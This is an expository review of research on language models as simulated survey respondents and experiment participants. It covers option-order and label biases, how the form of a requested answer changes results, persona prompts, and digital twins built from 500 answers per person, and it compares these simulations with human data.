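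Option order affects people too, but much less. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that reversing the options on a question about attention to politics in a 2024 American election survey changed the share of people choosing one answer by about 4.4 percentage points. Reversing the options shifted GPT-3.5's political self-description by more than 99 points. Researchers have since tested option order systematically across many survey questions.

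### How the order creates or removes an effect

The order of the answer options can also determine whether an experiment finds an effect. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman whose decision has a side effect. Of those asked about a harmful side effect, 82 percent said the chairman had brought it about intentionally, compared with only 23 percent of those asked about a helpful one. The Many Labs 2 participants also rated the chairman on a seven-point scale, giving him an average of 6.03 for blame and 2.54 for praise.

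In the original order, GPT-3.5 gave the maximum blame and the maximum praise, so it showed no asymmetry between them. In the reversed order, which listed the options from "a lot" to "none", it gave the most blame in 94 percent of runs and no praise in 96 percent, a larger asymmetry than people show. A researcher who used only the reversed order would have reported that the human result replicated.

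The simulated result of the movie-star study also depended on the order of the answer options. Making the prize uncertain had no effect in the original order, but reduced the preference for the kiss by 46 points in the reversed order. Many Labs 2 found a 4-point reduction, and the original study found a 35-point increase. A researcher could not have determined from the simulated answers alone which order to trust.

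### A large effect from a small spread

The less-is-better study, which compares a scarf and a coat as gifts, was one of the three that replicated the original finding. The coat costs more, but it is cheap for a coat, while the scarf is expensive for a scarf. When each person judges only one of the gifts, the scarf tends to get higher ratings for generosity.

| | Scarf, average (standard deviation) | Coat, average (standard deviation) | Difference | Cohen's d |
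|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Many Labs 2 | 5.50 (0.89) | 4.61 (1.34) | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.97 (0.16) | 3.99 (0.26) | 1.98 | 9.25 |

The model's effect size is 12 times the human one, but the difference between its average ratings is only about twice as large. Most of the excess comes from the model's small standard deviations, because Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation. With the human spread, the model's difference of 1.98 would give a d of about 1.7, which is still too large but plausible for a psychology experiment.

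Park and colleagues regard this as a milder form of the "correct answer" effect. Each condition has its own nearly fixed answer, but the statistical analysis can still be run because the two answers differ. A study can therefore pass the 99 percent rule with hardly any individual differences in its responses.

### Adding demographic details

Reviewers suggested that the answers were uniform because every prompt was the same. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the question about pushing the man, and told the model to respond as a person with a randomly chosen gender, age, religion, ethnicity and level of education. The model answered that the push was impermissible in all 982 usable replies, which covered 384 of the 432 possible combinations.

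This shows that demographic details don't always restore variation, but it is hard to generalize from. Park and colleagues tried only one question, the one on which people agreed most, with 83 percent on the same side. The model's answer to it had also stayed the same when the options were reversed. A persona might have had more influence on the political question, where the model seemed to have no answer of its own and a description of the person would provide one.

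More recent work suggests that richer personas do help. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, reran Many Labs 2 studies with several models and added psychological traits to the usual demographic ones. In their pilot results, personas made the variance of the answers 2.4 times as large, and the share of studies that agreed with Many Labs 2 rose from 7.7 to 37.5 percent. Those percentages look like 1 study out of 13 and 6 out of 16, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. With personas, agreement was much higher for findings that had replicated in people (55.6 percent) than for those that had not (14.3 percent).

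When Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini personas of 31 attributes, its answers had 62 percent of the variance of human answers. When they asked the same persona the same question three times, all three answers matched in 58 percent of cases. On average, differences between the personas accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in the answers.

### Many Labs 2 with other models

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave the same number of Many Labs 2 studies to GPT-4o and three small downloadable models. They kept the single-letter format and the 1,000 runs, but varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5. At 0.1 and 0.5, some answers hardly varied, and 12 effect sizes were above 4, with the largest at 21.6. Raising the temperature lowered effect sizes in most studies but also produced more unusable replies.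 At 1.5, two of the models gave usable data for only five studies.

Temperature also changed the conclusions. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o reproduced 57 percent of the usable findings that had replicated in people, compared with 33 percent at a temperature of 1. In three cases across all the models, changing only the temperature turned a significant effect into a significant one in the opposite direction.

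Saynova and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could use simulations to predict which findings would fail to replicate in people. At most settings, the models rarely confirmed a finding that had failed in Many Labs 2. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the scoring treated a study with no variation as a failed replication. A model that gave the same answer to everything would have been scored as failing to replicate every finding, reliable or not. Mistral 7B at temperature 1 provides better evidence, because it also reproduced 71 percent of the usable findings that had held up.

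### Larger replications

Models have a higher success rate in studies that cover many more experiments. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which Hullman and colleagues cite, simulates 156 published scenario-based experiments from leading psychology and management journals. The 2025 revision compares GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, the overall differences that one factor makes. They reproduced only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. They did worse on experiments about race, gender and ethics than on other topics.

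The simulated effects were also about two to three times as large as the published ones. They probably exceed what a large human sample would show by even more, because published effects tend to be too large. In Many Labs 2, the median replication effect was only a quarter of the original, and the published effects from the 156 experiments may be inflated too.

When the original study had found no effect, the models found a significant one in 68 to 83 percent of cases. Some of these may be real effects that a small human study missed, and Cui and colleagues note that simulated data contain less noise. But the figure also affects how to interpret the success rate, because a simulation that found significant differences that often for every effect and picked their direction at random would match 34 to 42 percent of the published main effects. The models matched about twice as many, so their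 results do contain information about direction.

Two other collections show a similar pattern. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) tested 133 published findings on media and marketing with simulated participants. It reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine laboratory experiments on business operations. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model failed to reproduce six of them, while the largest reproduced seven.

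Leakage could explain some of this success, since the models may have read the published papers. The test by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, published in Nature in 2026 as *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, addresses that objection. It now covers 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the real effects in studies that had not been published or posted by the end of the model's training. The experiments were preregistered and used nationally representative samples, so the human effects are unlikely to be badly inflated. But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary.

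### Recent models on single experiments

High success rates depend partly on which experiments researchers choose and how strictly they define success. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic studies and ran them on ten models. The studies included Knobe's chairman experiment and one on how people overestimate the extent to which others agree with them. They tested only hypotheses that later human research had supported.

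One score estimates the probability that the human and simulated data lead to the same conclusion about whether an effect is positive, negative or absent. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. A second score compares effect sizes, and a perfect match would give 1 while unrelated effects would give 0. The highest value was 0.29, and most were below 0.2. Many of the models were small, fast versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, so stronger models might do better.

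Personas did not consistently help here. A detailed backstory raised GPT-5 Nano's first score from 0.52 to 0.59 but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.54 to 0.48.

A single experiment shows how much the choice of model matters. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half of them also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. For every human rating, the researchers gave a model the headline, any label and a description of the person, and asked for one number. They set the temperature to 0 and analyzed the human and model ratings in the same way.

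The next table gives two of the results. The first is partial eta squared, the share of variation that the label explains after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The second is how much higher people rated headlines favoring their own political side than those favoring the other.

| | Effect of the label | Advantage for own side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
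| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | about 0 |

The label raised the average rating in people and had a significant effect in all three models, so a simple count of replications would include all three. But the effect in Llama was 56 times the effect in people, and Llama's simulated people did not favor headlines from their own side. GPT-5.2 came close to people on both measures, even with no randomness in its answers. Its answers still varied because the personas, headlines and labels did, and the effect size did not become extremely large as it had with GPT-3.5's scarf and coat.

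## Survey questions: option order, labels, and numbers or free text

Most survey questions ask people to pick an option from a list or a point on a scale. Reversing one such list from Many Labs 2 changed GPT-3.5's simulated respondents from strong conservatives to strong liberals. Larger studies show that such effects are common and that results also depend on whether a model answers with a letter, a number, a set of percentages or a sentence.

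### Letters and positions in a census questionnaire

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, surveyed 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance, education and employment, and the bureau's data on about 3.2 million people show how answers are distributed in the population.

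Each prompt labeled the options A, B, C and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers took the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next token, rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, and compared them with the share of people who gave each answer.

They measured how evenly the answers were spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. In the census, entropy varies greatly between questions. Men and women are almost equally common, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. But each base model had similar entropy on both questions, so the content of the question seemed to have little influence on its answers.

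To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated each question with the answers in different orders. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so "female" followed A in some prompts and B in others. They used every order for most questions, up to 5,000 orders for the longest lists, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. A model that responds only to content would choose A as often as any other letter across all these orders. The researchers call the departure from that equal share A-bias.

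All the models had substantial A-bias, a tendency to choose the option labeled A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. The letter itself contributed to the bias, because the bias remained when the researchers moved the label A to other positions in the list. The human tendency to favor options near the start of a list, by contrast, depends on position.

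### Why averaging over orders gives an even split

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the different option orders, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question, regardless of model size.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives the letter A a probability of 90 percent whatever the options are. Asked whether someone has given birth in the past year, it answers "yes" 90 percent of the time when "yes" is option A and 10 percent of the time when "no" is option A. Averaging the two orders gives 50 percent. This removes the effect of the letter, but the model wasn't responding to anything else, so the 50 percent is not an estimate of how many people gave birth. The same calculation also gives 50 percent for the question about sex, which is close to the true share only by coincidence.

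The number of option orders pooled also affects the results. Because GPT-3.5 almost always picked the last option, pooling just two orders would make its political answers in Many Labs 2 look extremely polarized. Pooling every possible order would instead spread the answers evenly across all seven options, like those of a population with no majority view.

Post-trained models' adjusted answers varied more between questions, so they did respond to content. Their answers were still generally more evenly split than the census, and post-training clearly brought answers closer to the census only in the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were nearer to an even split than to the census.

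This also affects studies of which groups a model represents. If 55 percent of one group and 80 percent of another answer "yes" to a question, a model that answers at random will look more like the first group, whatever text it learned from. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier reported that base models were most aligned with Americans who were moderate, lower-income, Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were the closest to an even split. The same pattern appeared in opinion surveys with about 1,500 American and 2,300 international questions.

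### Why human order effects are not an excuse

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five biases known from survey research, including option-order effects and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. The models generally did not show the human pattern. If they had, their sensitivity to order and wording might have made simulations more realistic.

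The researchers also added spelling mistakes, such as "zhink" for "think", which changed the models' answers even though people read past such errors without changing theirs. If a typing error can shift a model's answers, then a shift in the human direction after a change of option order is only weak evidence of a human-like bias.

People with firm views give the same answer whichever order the options appear in, so averaging over orders produces a result close to the population's views. If averaging a language model's answers in the same way leaves an even split on every question, those answers reflected no underlying opinion.

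The direction of the models' bias also varies from study to study. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for running questionnaires with language models, summarizes the same researchers' earlier tests of nine models. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, the opposite of a preference for A, which is normally listed first. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last.

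The table shows the share of responses that stayed fully the same after the researchers reversed the options or paraphrased the question.

| Model | Options reversed | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 2% |

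Within the Llama family, the largest model was by far the most stable, but size wasn't the only factor. Mistral 7B was less affected by reversed options than a Llama model ten times as large. Two-thirds of the models chose the middle category significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one, and 89 percent did so on an 11-point scale.

### The order of the questions

Question order can change people's answers. In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. It asked half the respondents about Clinton first and half about Gore first.

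| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest | 60% | 68% |

Both men's ratings depended on the order of the questions, but the share of people who said "yes" for one man and "no" for the other was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1 and 22.5 percent. This regularity is called the QQ equality, for "quantum question", because it follows from a theory that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement to describe how answering one question affects the next answer. It holds closely in 72 human datasets, most of them from national surveys.

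*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tested whether a language model shows the same regularity. The test can be useful even if the theory behind the equality is wrong. Kang proves that a habit of sometimes repeating one's first answer also satisfies the equality, as long as the habit is equally strong in both question orders.

Kang used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, and 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. For each pair, Kang gave the model the first question and recorded the probabilities of the two possible answers. Kang then entered each answer into the conversation in turn, followed by the second question, and recorded the probabilities again. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that followed it gives the probability of every combination.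 Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

Kang counted the equality as satisfied if the chance of two different answers changed by no more than 2 percentage points between the orders. In 13 of the 18 pairs, it changed by more than that. But for 17 pairs the model was almost certain of its answers, with more than half of the measured probabilities above 99 percent for one option. Passing the test means little in that case, because a model that always says "yes" to both questions has zero chance of giving different answers in either order and so satisfies the equality automatically.

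Swapping the labels A and B also changed the verdict for 4 of the 13 pairs that used them. For one pair from 1997, the change in the chance of different answers was −56 points with one labeling and +92 points with the other. Describing the model as a survey respondent from the year of the poll did not help much, since 7 of the 8 pairs tested that way still had near-certain answers. Kang concludes that researchers should check that a model's probabilities are spread out enough before interpreting them as a population's answers.

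Researchers also have to decide whether to ask the questions together or separately. Kreutner and colleagues simulated 7,530 respondents to an American election survey, who had rated their feelings toward 16 social groups from 0 to 100. They asked ten models the questions in separate conversations, one after another in the same conversation, or all in a single prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the single prompt matched the distribution of answers within demographic groups about 8 percent better than separate conversations did, and took less than half the computing time. The average error for individuals stayed near 18 points. Gemma 3 4B did best with separate conversations, so researchers have to test the choice for each model.

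### Four ways to get the same rating

The form of the answer matters as much as the order of the options. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely a 45-year-old on a tight budget is to buy a new toothpaste, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The table shows four ways to get an answer from a model, with invented replies.

| Method | What the model produces | What the researcher records |
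|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for the next token | 0%, 3%, 90%, 7% and 0% for the five points |
| A number | "3" | A single rating of 3 |
| Verbalized distribution | "1: 10%, 2: 15%, 3: 30%, 4: 30%, 5: 15%" | The percentages as written |
| Free text, coded later | "I might try it if it's on sale." | 3 or 4, depending on the coder |

Reading token probabilities requires access that some companies do not give, and a model may begin its reply with a word such as "My" instead of a number. Asking for a number avoids both problems. However, the number is a random draw from the same probabilities, so in this example 90 percent of repeated runs would return 3.

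A verbalized distribution is a written estimate of how answers would divide, which may differ from the model's own probabilities. GPT-4o, for instance, estimated public opinion better in a single call than 100 separate personas did. Free text is closest to what models learn to write, but a person or another program must then match each reply to a point on the scale.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight variants of these methods, using 32 million simulated answers from ten downloadable model configurations. The models predicted the answers of real respondents to four political surveys from descriptions of those people. Three surveys covered voting, in the United States in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025. The fourth had seven questions about social and cultural change in the United States.

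The next table shows five of the variants. The middle columns show how much better each method identified individual voters' choices than token probabilities did. The score runs from 0 to 1 and weights every party equally, even those with few voters. For the last column, the researchers reversed the order of the options and replaced their names with letters, then measured how well the models' answers agreed across these layouts. A 1 in this column means identical answers, and a 0 means no more agreement than chance. The last column covers only models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

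| Method | U.S. vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | Agreement across layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| One permitted answer | +0.15 | +0.24 | +0.22 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then one permitted answer | +0.14 | +0.22 | +0.20 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized distribution | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.22 | 0.60 |
| Free text, coded by the same model | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.18 | 0.76 |

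Token probabilities, one of the most popular methods in earlier research, did worst on all three votes, partly because they often gave no valid answer, especially with reasoning models. The methods differed much less on the questions about social change. Written reasoning did not consistently help. Leakage probably doesn't explain the results, since the pattern was similar for the 2025 election, which could not have been in most of the models' training data.

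The best method depends on the purpose of the study. Restricting the model to one permitted answer worked best for predicting individuals' answers on most of the surveys. Verbalized distributions consistently came closest to how answers were split within groups, such as women or people in their forties.

Consistent answers across layouts are also not always desirable. Ahnert and colleagues point out that a persona leaves much about a person undetermined, so identical answers every time may reflect more certainty than the description justifies.

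### Turning free text into a rating

Coding a reply as a single number discards its ambiguity. "I'd probably buy it" could be a 4 or a 5. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, propose a method that keeps some of this ambiguity by converting each reply into a distribution over the scale. They call it semantic similarity rating, and it has five steps:

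1. The model plays a consumer with a given age, gender, income and location. It sees a slide that describes a product and writes briefly how likely it is to buy the product.
2. A second program, an embedding model, converts the reply into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The embedding model does the same for five anchor sentences, one for each point on the scale, which the researchers have written in advance.
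4. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the reply and each anchor, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.
5. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides each result by the total, so that the five numbers sum to one.

If s₁ to s₅ are the similarities, the probability of rating r is:

p(r) = (s_r − s_min) / [(s₁ − s_min) + … + (s₅ − s_min)]

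Suppose the similarities are 0.40, 0.46, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.58. Subtracting 0.40 leaves 0, 0.06, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.18, which add up to 0.56. Dividing each by 0.56 gives probabilities of 0, 11, 21, 36 and 32 percent, and an average rating of 3.9. Without the subtraction, each point would get between 16 and 23 percent, because sentences about buying something have fairly similar embeddings even when they express opposite intentions.

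The subtraction always leaves one point with a probability of zero. Maier and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging the results from six sets of anchors. They then average over all simulated consumers to get the product's distribution.

They tested the method on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 American participants in total. The paper identifies the source only as a leading company in that market. Two of the nine authors work for Colgate-Palmolive and the other seven for PyMC Labs, a consulting firm that has published the software for the method. Both employers therefore have a commercial interest in the results.

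The table compares three ways of getting ratings from GPT-4o. Similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the human and synthetic cumulative distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. The next column gives the correlation between the synthetic averages and people's product preferences, as a percentage of the highest correlation that could be expected. That maximum is estimated from how much two random halves of the human participants differed.

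| Method | Similarity of distributions | Share of attainable correlation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 4.0 |
| A number | 0.26 | 82% | 3.0 |
| Free text, rated by GPT-4o | 0.72 | 85% | 3.7 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% | 3.8 |

When asked directly for a number, GPT-4o mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas people mostly chose 4 or 5. Its occasional 2s and 4s still tracked people's preferences fairly well, so a model's answers can vary too little and still rank products usefully. Telling GPT-4o to use more of the scale made the distributions slightly more realistic but the ranking worse.

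The 90 percent figure is relative to the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human data. The correlation itself, between human and synthetic averages, was 0.72. That is still a good result, especially because the products were hypothetical and the models are unlikely to have read the surveys in training.

The realistic distributions are less impressive than they look because some of their variety comes from the formula, not from differences between the simulated consumers. The formula spreads even a single reply over several points on the scale. Similarity can also improve while correlation gets worse. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details from the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash, similarity rose from 0.82 to 0.91, but the share of attainable correlation fell from 92 to 50 percent, using the best set of anchors in each case. The simulated consumers then liked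 nearly everything, as people did, but their ratings were much worse at predicting which products people preferred.

Maier and colleagues also compared the method with a conventional statistical program, which they trained on half of the surveys. The program reached 65 percent of the attainable correlation, but its only inputs were the product's category, price tier and source, and the participants' demographics. Without the product description, it had little chance of distinguishing similar products.

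Maier and colleagues adjusted the anchor sentences by hand for these 57 surveys, so the results do not show how well the same anchors would work on other surveys. In one trial with a different question, about the product's relevance, semantic similarity rating gave more realistic distributions than having the model rate its own text, but tracked people's preferences less well (82 versus 91 percent). The simulated consumers reproduced the effects of age and income fairly well, but not those of gender or region. The researchers suspect that the method works for toothpaste and similar products because people discuss them so much online, and they do not expect it to work for unfamiliar subjects.

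### A list of values or any number

Even a request for a number can take different forms. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a large European survey on aging and retirement. The survey's privacy rules do not allow researchers to send the data to a commercial service, so the team used Qwen3 14B, which they could run on their own computers. Several team members work for the insurance company AXA.

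Two of the questions asked for the chances of living to a certain age and of working full-time after 63. The researchers either listed the values from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 or asked for any number from 0 to 100. With the list, the answers bunched around a few values. The open question gave a smoother distribution, which the researchers judged better. Neither version corrected the average. For life expectancy, the paper calls the error an overestimate in one place and an underestimate in another.

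Models are also hyper-accurate on survey questions that have a correct answer. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10 percent interest. When the prompt gave only seven demographic details about a person, the model almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420. When the prompt also included about 175 of the person's other answers, the model made more of the mistakes people make, such as ignoring compounding. It still answered correctly far more often than people did, and it did not reproduce their "don't know" answers.

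### Can newer models pass for people?

Each answer in a completed questionnaire can look plausible even when the full set of answers is unlike any a person would give. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested this with data from 263 Lithuanian employees, who had rated 68 statements about their performance, work engagement and attitudes toward change. The researchers gave the profiles of 100 of these employees to 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered all 68 items in a single reply.

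A simple classifier trained to tell human questionnaires from synthetic ones could do so for every model. Its median score was 0.99, meaning that, given a random human questionnaire and a random synthetic one, it ranked them correctly 99 percent of the time. One difference was that the simulated employees used less of the scale. Within a single questionnaire, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people.

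These differences affect later analyses. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the synthetic data to build formulas for predicting real employees' performance, the formulas did worse on average than guessing the mean for everyone. Formulas built on human data explained 28 percent of the variation in performance. Telling the models to avoid the biases and showing them examples of real people's answers did not close the gap between the models and people.

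The researchers also calculated an overall score from 0 to 1 by combining several comparisons, including the distribution of answers to each item and the correlations between items. The best model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, and a statistical program with no language model, fitted to the other employees' answers, scored 0.82.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026) adds 11 newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and compares successive releases in ten product lines. In five lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. The newest release did not score higher by that much in any line. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.51, the lowest of the 47 models that generate text.

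The overall score can't rank the best models against real people, however, because it includes relationships between variables that differ a great deal even between two human samples of this size. When the researchers compared each sample with the 100 employees alone, a second group of 100 real people averaged 0.79, and the best model scored 0.84. The part of the score based on the distribution of answers to individual items still separates them clearly. The second human group reached 0.99 on that part, while no language model exceeded 0.90.

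### Probabilities instead of text

The same study tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. This avoids unreadable replies, but researchers who need one answer per person still have to choose how to get it from the probabilities.

Suppose the probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 percent. The average is 3.8, which rounds to 4, while the most probable rating is 5. A random draw could give any of the five. The choice of method had large effects. A model called Jev 1.13 scored 0.68 overall with rounded averages and 0.79 with the most probable rating. Among the 47 text-generating models, those scores would rank 27th and 5th.

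Random draws made the distribution of answers to each item much more realistic for all 14 models, but weakened the match with the human correlations between items, by more than half for seven of the models. The match weakened because the program draws each answer separately. A real employee who feels energetic at work will probably also report being enthusiastic about the job, but a simulated employee who is likely to rate both items highly can still get a 5 on one and a 2 on the other by chance.

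GPT-6 Luna, which is available in both forms, matched the human pattern of correlations better when it wrote all its answers in one reply, scoring 0.57 on that component compared with 0.34 as a decision model. This may be because answers written in sequence can depend on earlier ones. But the two versions also received different prompts through different services, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format.

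Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also treated each set of probabilities as a forecast of the real person's answer. For every decision model, the forecasts were worse than the answer frequencies of other employees, used without the profile. Even a regression fitted to real people's profiles and answers improved on those frequencies by only 1.0 percent. The profiles covered age, education, position, time in the job and similar details, which barely help predict how a particular employee will answer, whatever the response format.

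## Digital twins tested on 19 new studies

A digital twin's prompt can contain hundreds of a real person's earlier answers, which is far more information than the short profiles of the Lithuanian employees provided. If synthetic participants are too knowledgeable and too similar only because their personas lack detail, digital twins should do much better. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19 new studies and found only a modest improvement.

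### 500 answers per person

The twins come from a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited a sample of Americans representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and gave them four questionnaires in early 2025. The 2,058 people who completed all four spent an average of almost two and a half hours on them.

Of the 500 questions, 14 were about demographics, 279 about personality and 34 about economic preferences, such as willingness to take risks. Another 85 tested cognitive ability, including numeracy, financial literacy and the Cognitive Reflection Test. The rest repeated classic experiments on judgment or asked whether the person would buy certain products at given prices. A twin's prompt therefore includes the problems a person got wrong as well as her beliefs.

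Peng and colleagues invited the same people back between April and June 2025, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one of the new studies. The topics included hidden fees, luxury sweaters, hiring algorithms and political donations. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article.

They then gave GPT-4.1 each person's record, about 128,000 characters long, followed by the questionnaire the person had just completed. When a question had different versions, each twin got the one its human counterpart had seen. The researchers instructed the model to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". For comparison, they also ran the questionnaires with only the 14 demographic answers, and with no information about the person.

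### What the extra detail added

To measure accuracy, Peng and colleagues took the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, divided it by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the answers are one-sixth of the scale apart, and the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

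| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding nearly 500 answers to demographic information raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation is above zero even with no information about the person, because the twins still received different versions of some questions.

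The accuracy figures look high partly because an answer on a short scale can't be very far off. If people spread their answers evenly over a continuous scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75.

The full record improved the correlation more clearly. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate how much they feel a lack of control, from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. With demographics only, both twins might answer 3, so each is off by one point. With full records, the twins might answer 3 and 5. Each is still off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but the higher answer now belongs to the twin of the person who feels less in control.

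Similarly, in the real data on this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins might therefore give a researcher some help in identifying which people are most likely to support a policy, even if they are poor at predicting how strongly each person supports it.

The correlations also varied widely between questions. In a study with about 1,160 people, the correlation was 0.62 for a question about whether the government should help the poor, but only 0.13 for one about their father's level of education. The records include people's politics but not their parents' schooling, and almost all the twins said their fathers had finished high school and gone no further. This is the same kind of uniformity as the "correct answer" effect in the Many Labs 2 simulations, although here each prompt described a different person in great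 detail.

Twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When asked to rate the fairness of an advertising plan on a nine-point scale, 63 percent of twins and 20 percent of people answered 7, although the two averages were almost the same.

The twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented. On average, a twin's answers differed by 0.175 of the scale from those the model gave with no personal information, and by 0.252 from those of its human counterpart.

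The twins' correlation of 0.20 is low partly because of the records themselves. Peng and colleagues gave the same records to a conventional prediction program and trained it on real answers to the new questions. Even with answers from 650 people, its average correlation stayed below 0.29, so a correlation much higher than the twins' may not be possible with these records. The twins were given no answers to the new questions, but they matched the program when it was trained on answers from about 180 people.

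### Questions with a right answer

One of the new studies tested whether people understand the extra charges that companies add to their prices, such as a hotel's "resort fee" or an apartment building's "valet trash fee". Each of 400 people saw six fees and was asked to pick the right definition of each from four options. People got 51.75 percent right, while their twins got 99.88 percent right, or three mistakes in 2,400 answers.

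The same participants also rated how fair the fees were, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins, though the twins' ratings varied only half as much. A researcher who checked the simulation against people's average fairness rating might have trusted the twins' answers about knowledge too.

Another study asked 591 people about the recommendation systems of Netflix and TikTok. Most knew that these systems use a viewer's past behavior (93 percent for Netflix and 90 percent for TikTok), so the twins could score only slightly higher, at over 99 percent. The difference was much larger for questions about what people do with this knowledge.

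| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Rate Netflix content in order to influence recommendations | 54% | 99% |
| Scroll faster or otherwise change behavior when Netflix shows unwanted content | 31% | 94% |
| Rate TikTok content in order to influence recommendations | 53% | 78% |
| Scroll faster or otherwise change behavior when TikTok shows unwanted content | 51% | 96% |

These questions have no correct answer, but the twins described what a patient, well-informed user would do. Some twins also contradicted themselves. Just over half of the TikTok twins said they never used the app, so at least 47 percent must have both denied using it and described how they react to its videos.

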